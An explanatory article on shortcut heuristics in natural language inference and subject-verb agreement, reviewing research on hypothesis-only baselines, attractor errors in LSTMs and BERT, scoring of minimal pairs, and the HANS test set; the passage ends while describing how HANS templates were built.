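# Shortcut heuristics in natural language inference and subject-verb agreement, and the order in which models learn them

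## The two tasks, and what a shortcut heuristic is

A shortcut heuristic is a simple decision rule that gives the right answer on most examples of a task but is not the rule that the task's designers want to test. Neural networks trained on language often learn such rules, so they can score well without the ability that the task is supposed to measure. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) gives the example of paraphrase identification, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. A program can get a large share of the pairs right by answering "yes" whenever the sentences share many words.

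Much of the research on these heuristics uses two tasks, natural language inference and subject-verb agreement.

### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a system classifies how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The usual labels are entailment (the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is), contradiction (it is definitely false) and neutral (it might be true). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", since the dogs may not be puppies and may be running for another reason.

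These sentences come from the instructions for the writers of the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 online crowdworkers read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs, split almost equally among the three labels. Four more people then labelled each pair in about a tenth of the corpus, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases. The labels record what ordinary readers infer with some knowledge of the world, a looser standard than logical proof.

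Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone calls. Their dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs, all from five of the genres. Its test data has a "matched" part from those five genres and a "mismatched" part from the other five. The mismatched premises come from different kinds of text than the training premises, but crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in the same way, three for each premise, with one for each label.

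### Subject-verb agreement

An English verb in the present tense takes a singular or plural form to match its subject, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". The verb agrees with the head noun of the subject, which need not be the noun closest to the verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural to match "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before it.

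*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) turned this rule into a test for neural networks. The network receives a sentence up to the verb and has to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. An attractor is a noun between the subject and the verb that has the opposite number from the subject, like "cabinet" here. The name comes from research on people, who also make more agreement mistakes when such a noun intervenes. Any number of words can separate the subject from the verb, so looking back over a fixed number of words is not enough to apply the rule in general. A program has to work out, in some form, which noun is the subject.

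### The models and their training

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers using many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, start out random. During training, a program computes the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the expected output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this many times over a large set of examples.

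*Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) describes the two model designs that matter here. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a sentence from left to right and keeps a running list of numbers that represents everything read so far. Learned "gates" control how much each new word changes that list. Instead of a running list, a transformer uses attention, which lets the computation at each word draw directly on other words in the text, however far away they are.

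A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to words in context, such as each word that could come next. Pretraining is the long first stage, when the network learns to predict words in a large body of raw text. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task, such as the MNLI pairs. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can give one model the same test at many points in its training.

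Models normally need fine-tuning for NLI, because raw text has no entailment labels. Researchers can test agreement without fine-tuning by giving a pretrained language model the words "the keys to the cabinet" and checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

### One heuristic for each task

For NLI, the lexical-overlap heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrate it with a passive sentence. The heuristic correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". But it ignores word order, so it still predicts entailment when the two nouns in the premise are swapped, even though "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge".

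The corresponding heuristic for agreement is to make the verb agree with the most recent noun. It works on "the keys are on the table". It also works on a sentence from Linzen and colleagues that begins "Alluvial soils carried in the floodwaters add nutrients", because "floodwaters" is plural like the subject, "soils". After "the keys to the cabinet", it wrongly gives "is" because "cabinet" is singular.

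A counterexample is an example on which the heuristic and the intended rule give different answers. On every other example where the heuristic applies, the two rules agree, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model uses one rather than the other.

### Why an ordinary test score does not settle the matter

Researchers usually collect one dataset and split it at random into a training set and a test set. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, points out that any correlation in the training set will therefore hold, approximately, in the test set. His example is the word "not", which appears far more often in contradictions than in entailments because crowdworkers can contradict a sentence by simply negating it. A network that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will do well on both sets, but it will be wrong about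 "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", where the first sentence entails the second.

The point is easiest to see in numbers. Let *p* be the share of counterexamples in the test set, and call the rest ordinary examples. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − *p*) × accuracy on ordinary examples + *p* × accuracy on counterexamples.

Suppose counterexamples make up 5% of the data. A model that uses only the heuristic gets every ordinary example right and every counterexample wrong, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%. A model that has learned the intended rule but makes errors on 5% of examples of each kind also has 95% overall accuracy, but its accuracy on counterexamples is 95%. Overall accuracy guarantees that a model gets some counterexamples right only when it exceeds 1 − *p*, where *p* is the proportion of counterexamples in the data. For example, a model with 99%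 overall accuracy must get at least 80% of the counterexamples right, because ordinary examples account for at most 95 of the 99 percentage points.

Five per cent is a realistic figure for agreement. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns before the verb, and estimated from its errors that the nouns alone can settle around 95% of cases. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that 71,704 of about 1.58 million sentences in a corpus derived from theirs, or roughly 4.5%, have one to four attractors. The lexical-overlap heuristic is similarly accurate in SNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist wholly of words from their premise, against 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. If the three labels are equally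 common, "entailment" is the right answer for about 96% of such hypotheses.

McCoy and colleagues argue that when a heuristic gives the right output on nearly all the training examples, minimizing the loss puts little pressure on a model to learn anything better. Researchers can test for such a heuristic by building a test set with many counterexamples to it and reporting accuracy on them separately, as McCoy and colleagues did for NLI with their test set, HANS.

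### An early sign: NLI without the premise

Before anyone had tested for overlap in this way, two groups found that a classifier could label many NLI examples correctly without the premise. Such a hypothesis-only classifier trains on only the hypotheses and their labels. Since the label describes a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, the classifier should do no better than a program that always gives the most common label.

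Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and two-word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The LSTM's MNLI figures are from the development sets because the test labels were not public.

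| | Commonest label | fastText, hypothesis only | LSTM, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The classifiers are almost as accurate on the mismatched part of MNLI, whose genres are absent from training, as on the matched part. The clues they learned therefore carry over to new genres, which suggests that the clues come from how people write hypotheses rather than from the subject matter.

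Gururangan and colleagues identified several of the clues. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are associated with contradiction, generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment, and clauses of cause or purpose with neutral. Length is also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words or punctuation marks are neutral. Some of these patterns may come from the annotators' instructions, whose sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the generic words.

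Not every dataset has this weakness. Poliak and colleagues tested their classifier on ten datasets, and on six of them it did better than always guessing the most common label. Its relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. On the other four, including one for which people only judged existing pairs of image captions, the classifier predicted the most common label every time.

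Networks that do receive the premise may use the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "Easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and "Hard" pairs, which it had not. The strongest of three full NLI networks scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The gap fits that conclusion, but the network cannot have followed only fastText's rule, because it would then have scored 0% on the Hard pairs. Those pairs may also be hard for unrelated reasons.

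Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) made the objection directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on the ordinary SNLI pairs and tested it on the rewritten ones. It got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. So the model did use the premise, though less dependably than its 91% on the standard test set would suggest. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input may still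 rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model for SNLI still relies on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to predict contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also reach high accuracy when large language models, rather than crowdworkers, write the pairs.

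### Two ways to score a minimal pair

Agreement tests often use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. "The key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet" differ only in the number of the subject, which changes the correct verb from "is" to "are". Some researchers score each sentence separately, while others give credit only if the model gets both right. The stricter convention is also common outside grammar, where *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls it contrast consistency.

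The choice between the two counts matters most for a model with a fixed preference. A model that always prefers the singular verb gets the first sentence of every pair right and the second wrong, so it scores 50% by the lenient count and 0% by the strict one. The next table lists these scores for four rules, assuming that every combination of singular and plural nouns is equally common and that the sentences in each pair differ in the number of the subject.

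| Rule | key … cabinet | key … cabinets | keys … cabinet | keys … cabinets | Each sentence counts | Both must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always singular | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% | 0% |
| Agree with the nearest noun | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | half right | half right | half right | half right | 50% | 25% |
| Agree with the subject | right | right | right | right | 100% | 100% |

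Strict scoring separates the coin flip from the two fixed rules, but neither scoring convention separates "always singular" from "nearest noun". Only the four middle columns do that.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how far the two scores can differ. If a model gets a share *a* of all sentences right, its strict score, the share of pairs with both members right, lies between 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and *a*. A model that gets 50% of sentences right can have a strict score anywhere from 0% to 50%, but one that gets 90% right must have a strict score of at least 80%, so the choice of convention matters less as models improve.

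The scoring method matters a good deal for studies that begin with untrained models. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, score each sentence separately and average over the conditions. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, count a pair as correct only if the model gets both sentences right. Both groups tested early checkpoints of Pythia models and found a phase in which the models almost always assign a higher probability to "is" than to "are". Accuracy in that phase is below 2% when scored by pair, but close to 50% when scored by sentence.

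## Subject-verb agreement in LSTMs: errors when another noun intervenes

Sentences with attractors are uncommon, so Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million sentences from English Wikipedia. They cut each one just before a present-tense verb, and the network had to predict whether that verb was singular or plural. The original sentence contained the answer, so nobody had to mark the subjects by hand. The researchers trained the network on only 9% of the sentences and kept 90%, about 1.21 million, for testing, to have enough examples of the rarer constructions.

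The network was a small LSTM with 50 hidden units, which means that its running summary of the sentence consists of 50 numbers. Each word entered as an arbitrary symbol without its spelling, so the network could not use the final "s" of "keys" to recognize a plural. For most nouns it had to work out the number from the verbs that followed them in training. (Words outside the 10,000 most frequent were an exception. The researchers replaced them with a part-of-speech tag that does show number, which affected 7.1% of the subjects.)

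For comparison, the researchers trained two LSTMs on only the nouns of each sentence, in their original order. One received common nouns such as "dogs", and the other also received pronouns and names. Without words like "of" and "that", these baselines had little evidence of which noun was the subject.

The full network was wrong on 0.83% of the test sentences, against 4.2% for the common-noun baseline and 4.5% for the all-noun baseline, so the words between the nouns helped a good deal.

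### Errors with attractors

When no noun came between the subject and the verb, the error rate hardly changed as the distance between them grew to 15 words. An intervening noun of the same number as the subject raised the error rate only slightly, from 0.4% to 0.7% for singular subjects and from 1% to 1.4% for plural ones. When the last intervening noun was an attractor, however, the error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. The baselines' error rates on these sentences were 46.4% with common nouns and 40% with all nouns.

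Linzen and colleagues then looked at sentences in which every intervening noun was an attractor, such as "The roses in the vase by the door are red". The full network's error rate rose gradually with the number of attractors and reached 17.6% with four. The noun-only network's error rate reached 84%.

An error rate of 84% is much worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, or the roughly 32% from always answering "singular", since 68% of the subjects in the corpus are singular. To do worse than random guessing, a network has to respond consistently to something that points to the wrong answer, in this case probably the attractors. The rules "agree with the most recent noun" and "agree with the majority of the nouns" both fail on every one of these sentences, the second because four attractors outnumber one subject. We cannot tell from the error rate which of these two rules the baseline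 had learned.

It is possible to estimate how often a rule of this kind decided the answer. Suppose it did so in a share *h* of the sentences and the baseline guessed on the rest. Then

error rate = *h* + (1 − *h*)/2,

and an error rate of 84% gives *h* = 68%. If the baseline got the remaining sentences right instead of guessing, *h* would be 84%. The same reasoning puts a ceiling on the full network. Since the nearest-noun rule is always wrong here, it can have decided at most 17.6% of the full network's answers with four attractors.

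### What the network used to find the subject

In sentences with one attractor and no other intervening noun, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause that began with a function word such as "that", and 25% with a relative clause that had no such word. In "The landmarks this article lists here are", an example of the hardest type, the attractor "article" is the subject of "lists", and no word like "that" marks where the clause begins. Linzen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a fair amount of syntax but relied too heavily on function words.

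They found some support for this inside the network. They gave it 80 short fragments such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". The next verb should be plural after the first, to match "toys", and singular after the second, to match "boy". The network was right on all 40 fragments with "of" and on 37 of the 40 with "that". One of its 50 units kept the first noun's number throughout the phrase with "of", but reset at "that" and then took on the second noun's number. The effect faded in a longer fragment, "The houses that the man from the office across the street", and the network wrongly predicted a plural verb.

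Some mistakes did not involve an ordinary attractor. The researchers read 200 of the 8,890 sentences that most of their 20 trained copies of the network got wrong. In "Conservation refugees live", the copies seemed to treat the first word of the compound as its head. In "The ship that the player drives has", they predicted a plural verb even though the sentence has no plural noun, perhaps because "drives" can also be a plural noun.

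### Four ways to train the network

A network given the correct verb number for every training sentence gets far more direct feedback than a child or an ordinary language model. Linzen and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs of the same size on the same corpus with other objectives.

| Objective | Input | What the network learns to predict | Errors, all test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | Words before the verb | Singular or plural | 0.83% |
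| Verb inflection | Words before the verb, and the verb's singular form | Singular or plural | 0.80% |
| Grammaticality judgment | Whole sentence, with the verb's number flipped in half the cases | Grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | Words so far | The next word | 6.78% |

Knowing the verb helps slightly, since "people" is a more plausible subject of "eat" than "capital" is. Grammaticality judgment is harder because the network gets one label for the whole sentence, without being shown where the mistake is. The language model's error rate comes from comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of the original verb.

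The language model made more errors overall than the noun-only baselines, although those baselines were trained directly on verb number. Its error rate was 32.6% with one attractor and well above 50% with several, so its predictions also followed the misleading nouns.

One objection is that the language model had a much harder task, choosing among 10,000 possible next words with only 50 units. The researchers therefore tested a language model released by Google, which had more than 300 times as many units and a training corpus of a billion words, on 500 sentences for each number of attractors. It still made errors on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor, and with four it did worse than a program that always predicted "singular". They concluded that predicting words is not enough for a network to learn agreement, and that language models need more direct training on syntax where syntax matters.

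### Better language models on the same test

Two groups challenged this conclusion in 2018. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, also addressed the fact that meaning could give away the answer in the original test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could pick the right verb because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. The researchers removed such clues by replacing the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, so that "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The last verb must still be singular, but a model can no longer use meaning to choose it.

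The researchers trained LSTM language models with up to 650 units per layer on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. The test sentences had at least three words between the two words that agree. They tested subject-verb agreement and other kinds, such as adjective-noun agreement in Russian. The researchers also made nine nonsense versions of each sentence. Accuracy in the table is in per cent, and the "five-word LSTM" received only a short window of text.

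| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences in the test | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| Always the more frequent form, nonsense | 54.1 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 54.0 |
| Five-word LSTM, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Full LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Full LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

Accuracy is 7 to 14 percentage points lower on nonsense versions of the sentences, so meaning accounts for part of the ordinary score. But accuracy stays far above the rate for always choosing the more frequent form. The full LSTM also beats the LSTM limited to five words in every language, so it uses words further back. The English result is the weakest, and it rests on only two constructions and 41 original sentences, some of which are ambiguous. For example, after "if you have any questions or", both "need" and "needs" are acceptable if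 read as nouns.

Gulordava and colleagues then tested their English model on the 2016 sentences, after removing any that also appeared in its training text. The model made far fewer errors than either of the 2016 language models and did almost as well as the network trained directly on verb number. They credited careful tuning of the training settings but did not determine which differences mattered.

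*LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) used the same training and test sentences as the 2016 study and varied the size of the language model. The next table gives the error rates in per cent. The top row contains the 2016 results, and its last three figures are approximate because Kuncoro and colleagues read them off a chart.

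| Language model | 1 attractor | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units, 2016 | 32.6 | about 50 | about 65 | about 70 |
| 50 units, retrained | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.7 |
| 150 units | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| 350 units | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Google's model, tested again | 8.0 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 20.0 |

Kuncoro and colleagues named capacity as one reason for the discrepancy, and the drop in error rate from 34.7% to 13.8% with four attractors supports them. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because retraining at the original 50 units cut the error rate with one attractor from 32.6% to 8.0%, a larger drop than any from adding units. Both groups also tested the same public release of the Google model, yet its error rate with one attractor was 28.5% in one study and 8.0% in the other. Neither size nor training can account for that difference, so it presumably comes from how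 the two groups ran the test.

In networks with 50 units, direct training on verb number halves the error rate on sentences with four attractors, from 34.7% for the retrained language model to 17.6% for the 2016 number-prediction network. A language model with 150 units does about as well without that training.

In the same paper, a network that builds phrases explicitly as it reads, combining "the flowers in the vase" into a single unit, made about 30% fewer errors than the best ordinary LSTM on sentences with four or five attractors. An ordinary LSTM did not improve when it received the same phrase structure as extra symbols in its input.

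### Accuracy by construction

Wikipedia has few examples of the constructions that are hardest for a network, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs of sentences, most of them for testing agreement. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, and a model is right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. They trained an LSTM language model on the same Wikipedia text as Gulordava's English models, with the same settings. A second LSTM also learned to label each word with its grammatical category. People recruited online saw both sentences of a pair and chose the more acceptable one.

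| Construction | Example | LSTM | LSTM with grammar labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author laughs | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Inside a "that"-type complement | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57% | 69% | 85% |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile | 56% | 74% | 88% |
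| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50% | 57% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 84% | 89% | 78% |

In the last two rows the example is the same, but the verb under test is "swims" in one and "love" in the other.

The LSTM does well when the subject is next to the verb. Its 99% accuracy in the second row also rules out a simple "agree with the first noun" rule, which would fail whenever "bankers" and "officer" differ in number. When a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, accuracy falls almost to 50%, the level expected from guessing. However, Marvin and Linzen also report accuracy for each combination of singular and plural nouns across an object relative clause, and those figures show a pattern that guessing would not produce. The table below converts them into how often the LSTM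 gave the singular verb the higher probability.

| Sentence up to the verb | Correct verb | Singular verb won, LSTM | Singular verb won, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes | singular | 83% | 96% |
| The author that the ministers like | singular | 51% | 90% |
| The authors that the minister likes | plural | 82% | 23% |
| The authors that the ministers like | plural | 50% | 20% |

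People's answers follow the main subject, "author" or "authors", but the LSTM's hardly depend on it. The LSTM chooses the singular verb about 82% of the time after "minister" and about half the time after "ministers", whichever form the main subject has. So its choices reflect the noun inside the clause and a general preference for singular verbs. When the correct verb is plural and "minister" is singular, both favor the wrong verb, and accuracy is only 18%. Average accuracy over the four cases is 50%.

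Marvin and Linzen also plotted the probability of each word and found that the LSTM typically gives the grammatical verb the higher probability even in sentences with object relative clauses, which does not fit well with the numbers above.

Almost the same kind of model did well for Gulordava and colleagues and badly here. Marvin and Linzen suggest that their constructions are harder than the ones that turn up in a small annotated corpus. The choice of verb also mattered. In the simplest construction, the LSTM was always right with "is" and "are" but only 60% right with "swims". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) tested a wider range of verbs and reports that language models still have trouble with agreement on verbs that are unlikely in the context, but that the verb forms they are likely to produce are mostly correct. A test with a few hand-picked verbs can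 therefore overstate or understate how well a model handles agreement.

### Agreement in Basque

The 2016 finding that an LSTM learns agreement well when trained directly on verb number came from English, where a verb agrees with one noun. A Basque verb can agree with three, so in a sentence like "the cashiers gave the books to the customer", its form shows the number of the givers, the books and the recipient. Basque word order is also fairly free, and the noun ending "-ak" can mark either a singular giver or a plural object.

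Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, trained an LSTM on 935,730 sentences from the Basque Wikipedia. The network read each sentence in both directions with one verb hidden, and had to answer "singular", "plural" or "none" for each of three roles: the ergative (roughly, the subject of a verb that has an object), the absolutive (the object, or the subject of a verb without one) and the dative (the indirect object). It was right 87.1% of the time for the ergative, 93.8% for the absolutive and 98.0% for the dative. The 98.0% means little because only about 3.5% of the sentences contain a dative, so "none" is nearly always right. The network found just 54.9% of the datives.

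These scores cover all sentences, including easy ones, on which the English network was more than 99% accurate. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the Basque network, because Basque speakers often leave out the subject. In 55% of the sentences whose verb marks a plural ergative, no word has the matching ending, so the network's prediction has to rely on context.

For this reason, the researchers also reversed the task. They removed the case endings from the nouns, left the verbs intact and had the network restore the endings, to check whether it simply matched each noun to the closest verb. In sentences with the verb "da" ("is"), its F1 score for "-ak" was 84.1 out of 100 when the closest verb was the right one and 76.9 when it was not. (F1 combines how many endings the network finds with how many of its answers are right.) For "-ek", the scores were closer, at 77.2 and 75.1. The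 distance between noun and verb also differed between the two groups of sentences, and Ravfogel and colleagues call their evidence for a closest-verb heuristic tentative.

### BERT

In 2018, Google researchers released BERT, a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. An earlier comparison had found transformers worse than LSTMs at agreement, and Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, expected BERT to do badly too. He tested it without fine-tuning by hiding the verb in each sentence and comparing BERT's scores for the singular and plural forms.

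BERT was right 96% to 97% of the time on the 2016 sentences, with little change from one attractor to four. On Gulordava's English nonsense sentences, the smaller of two BERT versions scored 83%, against 74% for the LSTM. On Marvin and Linzen's templates, the smaller version scored 85% when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb and 89% when an object relative clause did. People had scored 85% on both. The larger version often scored slightly lower.

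Goldberg warns against comparing these figures directly with the earlier ones, because BERT had more training text and also received the words after the verb, which can reveal the correct form. He did not test "is" and "are" in the natural and nonsense sentences because the words after them often show the subject's number ("are doctors"). He also dropped sentences whose verb forms were not single items in BERT's vocabulary. The results on the template sentences are more convincing because those sentences offer fewer clues after the verb. In "the game that the guard hates is bad", the word "bad" fits "is" and "are" equally well.

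### How much of the 2016 conclusion survived

Later work refuted the claim that predicting words is not enough to learn agreement. Kuncoro and colleagues did so for the natural test sentences, using the same data and objective, and Gulordava and colleagues showed that the networks' success does not depend on meaning alone. In their 2020 review, Linzen and Baroni accept that word prediction can teach a network a lot about agreement.

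The evidence that LSTMs use heuristics has held up better. Even the 350-unit language model makes more than four times as many errors with four attractors as with one, and an LSTM that handles most Wikipedia sentences can still predict the verb's number without using the subject when an object relative clause separates them. Linzen and Baroni note that LSTM language models also give too much weight to the first noun of a sentence and tend to treat relative clauses as short, since English has no word to mark where such a clause ends. But all of these studies tested models only after training, so they cannot show whether the models learned the nearest-noun rule before the subject rule.

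### People make the same kind of mistake

Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, give examples of attraction errors from speech, such as "The time for fun and games are over". In three experiments, they had speakers complete the beginnings of sentences and varied the noun just before the verb. A plural noun in that position greatly affected the number of agreement errors. Whether the noun referred to something living made no difference, nor did the amount of material between the subject and the verb. Brehm and colleagues (2022) note that the same task reliably produces errors in Dutch, German, French, Hebrew and Italian.

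Linguists usually treat attraction errors as slips by people who know the rule, since speakers can often recognize the mistake themselves. An attraction error by a network therefore does not prove that the network lacks the rule. The pattern of errors over many sentences is better evidence, and comparisons of that pattern between networks and people have given mixed results.

In Italian, Gulordava and colleagues found that people were only slightly more accurate than the LSTM, scoring 94.5% against 92.1% on the original sentences and 88.4% against 85.5% on nonsense sentences. People also tended to do better on the sentences where the model favoured the correct form more strongly. In contrast, Linzen and Leonard (2018) found in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* that relative clauses increased the error rate in networks but reduced it in people.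 Additional attractors increased it further in networks but not in people. They concluded that networks and people represent syntax in fundamentally different ways, at least in some respects. The result for additional attractors may depend on the language or the task, because people's accuracy in the Italian experiment fell as the number of attractors grew.

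## The HANS test: word overlap taken for entailment

Researchers can find enough sentences with attractors in Wikipedia, but counterexamples to the overlap heuristic are much rarer in NLI datasets. McCoy and colleagues therefore generated their own. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 sentence pairs. In every pair the hypothesis consists of words from the premise, but in half of them the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

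### Three nested heuristics

HANS targets the lexical-overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it. The subsequence heuristic treats any unbroken stretch of a premise's words as entailed by the premise. The constituent heuristic does the same for any complete phrase or clause in the premise.

| Heuristic | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
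| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

A complete clause in the premise is an unbroken stretch of words, and any such stretch is made up of the premise's words. The constituent heuristic is therefore a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical-overlap heuristic. A model that follows the lexical-overlap heuristic will get all three examples in the last column wrong. A model that follows only the constituent heuristic can still get the example about the senator and the lawyer right, because "the lawyer danced" is not a phrase of the premise.

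### Why MNLI invites the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs to which each heuristic applies, and counted how often it gives the right answer.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves the pairs whose hypothesis reorders or skips words of the premise. The lexical overlap heuristic is right on 884 of these pairs and wrong on 189, an accuracy of 82%. Only 14 pairs contradict the subsequence heuristic without also contradicting the constituent heuristic.

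The 261 counterexamples make up about one in 1,500 training pairs, so a model that gets them all wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) counts 727 such pairs, perhaps because it matches words differently, but that is still under 0.2% of the data.

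Many of the 261 pairs may not count against the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by keeping the overlap heuristic and adding a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 pairs in the training set as evidence that the order and grouping of the words matter.

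A pilot study provides direct evidence that models learn this second shortcut. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018) tested five LSTM models on 88 pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story". The models were right on 3% to 24% of the pairs. Most of their correct answers were on pairs whose premise contained an irrelevant negation, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance". When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%.

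Counterexamples are probably scarce because of how crowdworkers write hypotheses. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that workers reuse the premise's words to save effort when they need an entailed sentence. When they need a false sentence, they have little reason to pick an odd fragment of the premise. For example, someone contradicting "Alice believes Mary is lying" is unlikely to write "Alice believes Mary".

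### Building the sentences

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. One template, with slots for two nouns, a preposition and a verb, produces premises like "The lawyer by the actor ran". Its hypothesis is always the second noun with the verb, here "The actor ran". To keep the three groups separate, the researchers made sure that no pair in the lexical-overlap group also fits the subsequence heuristic and none in the subsequence group also fits the constituent heuristic.

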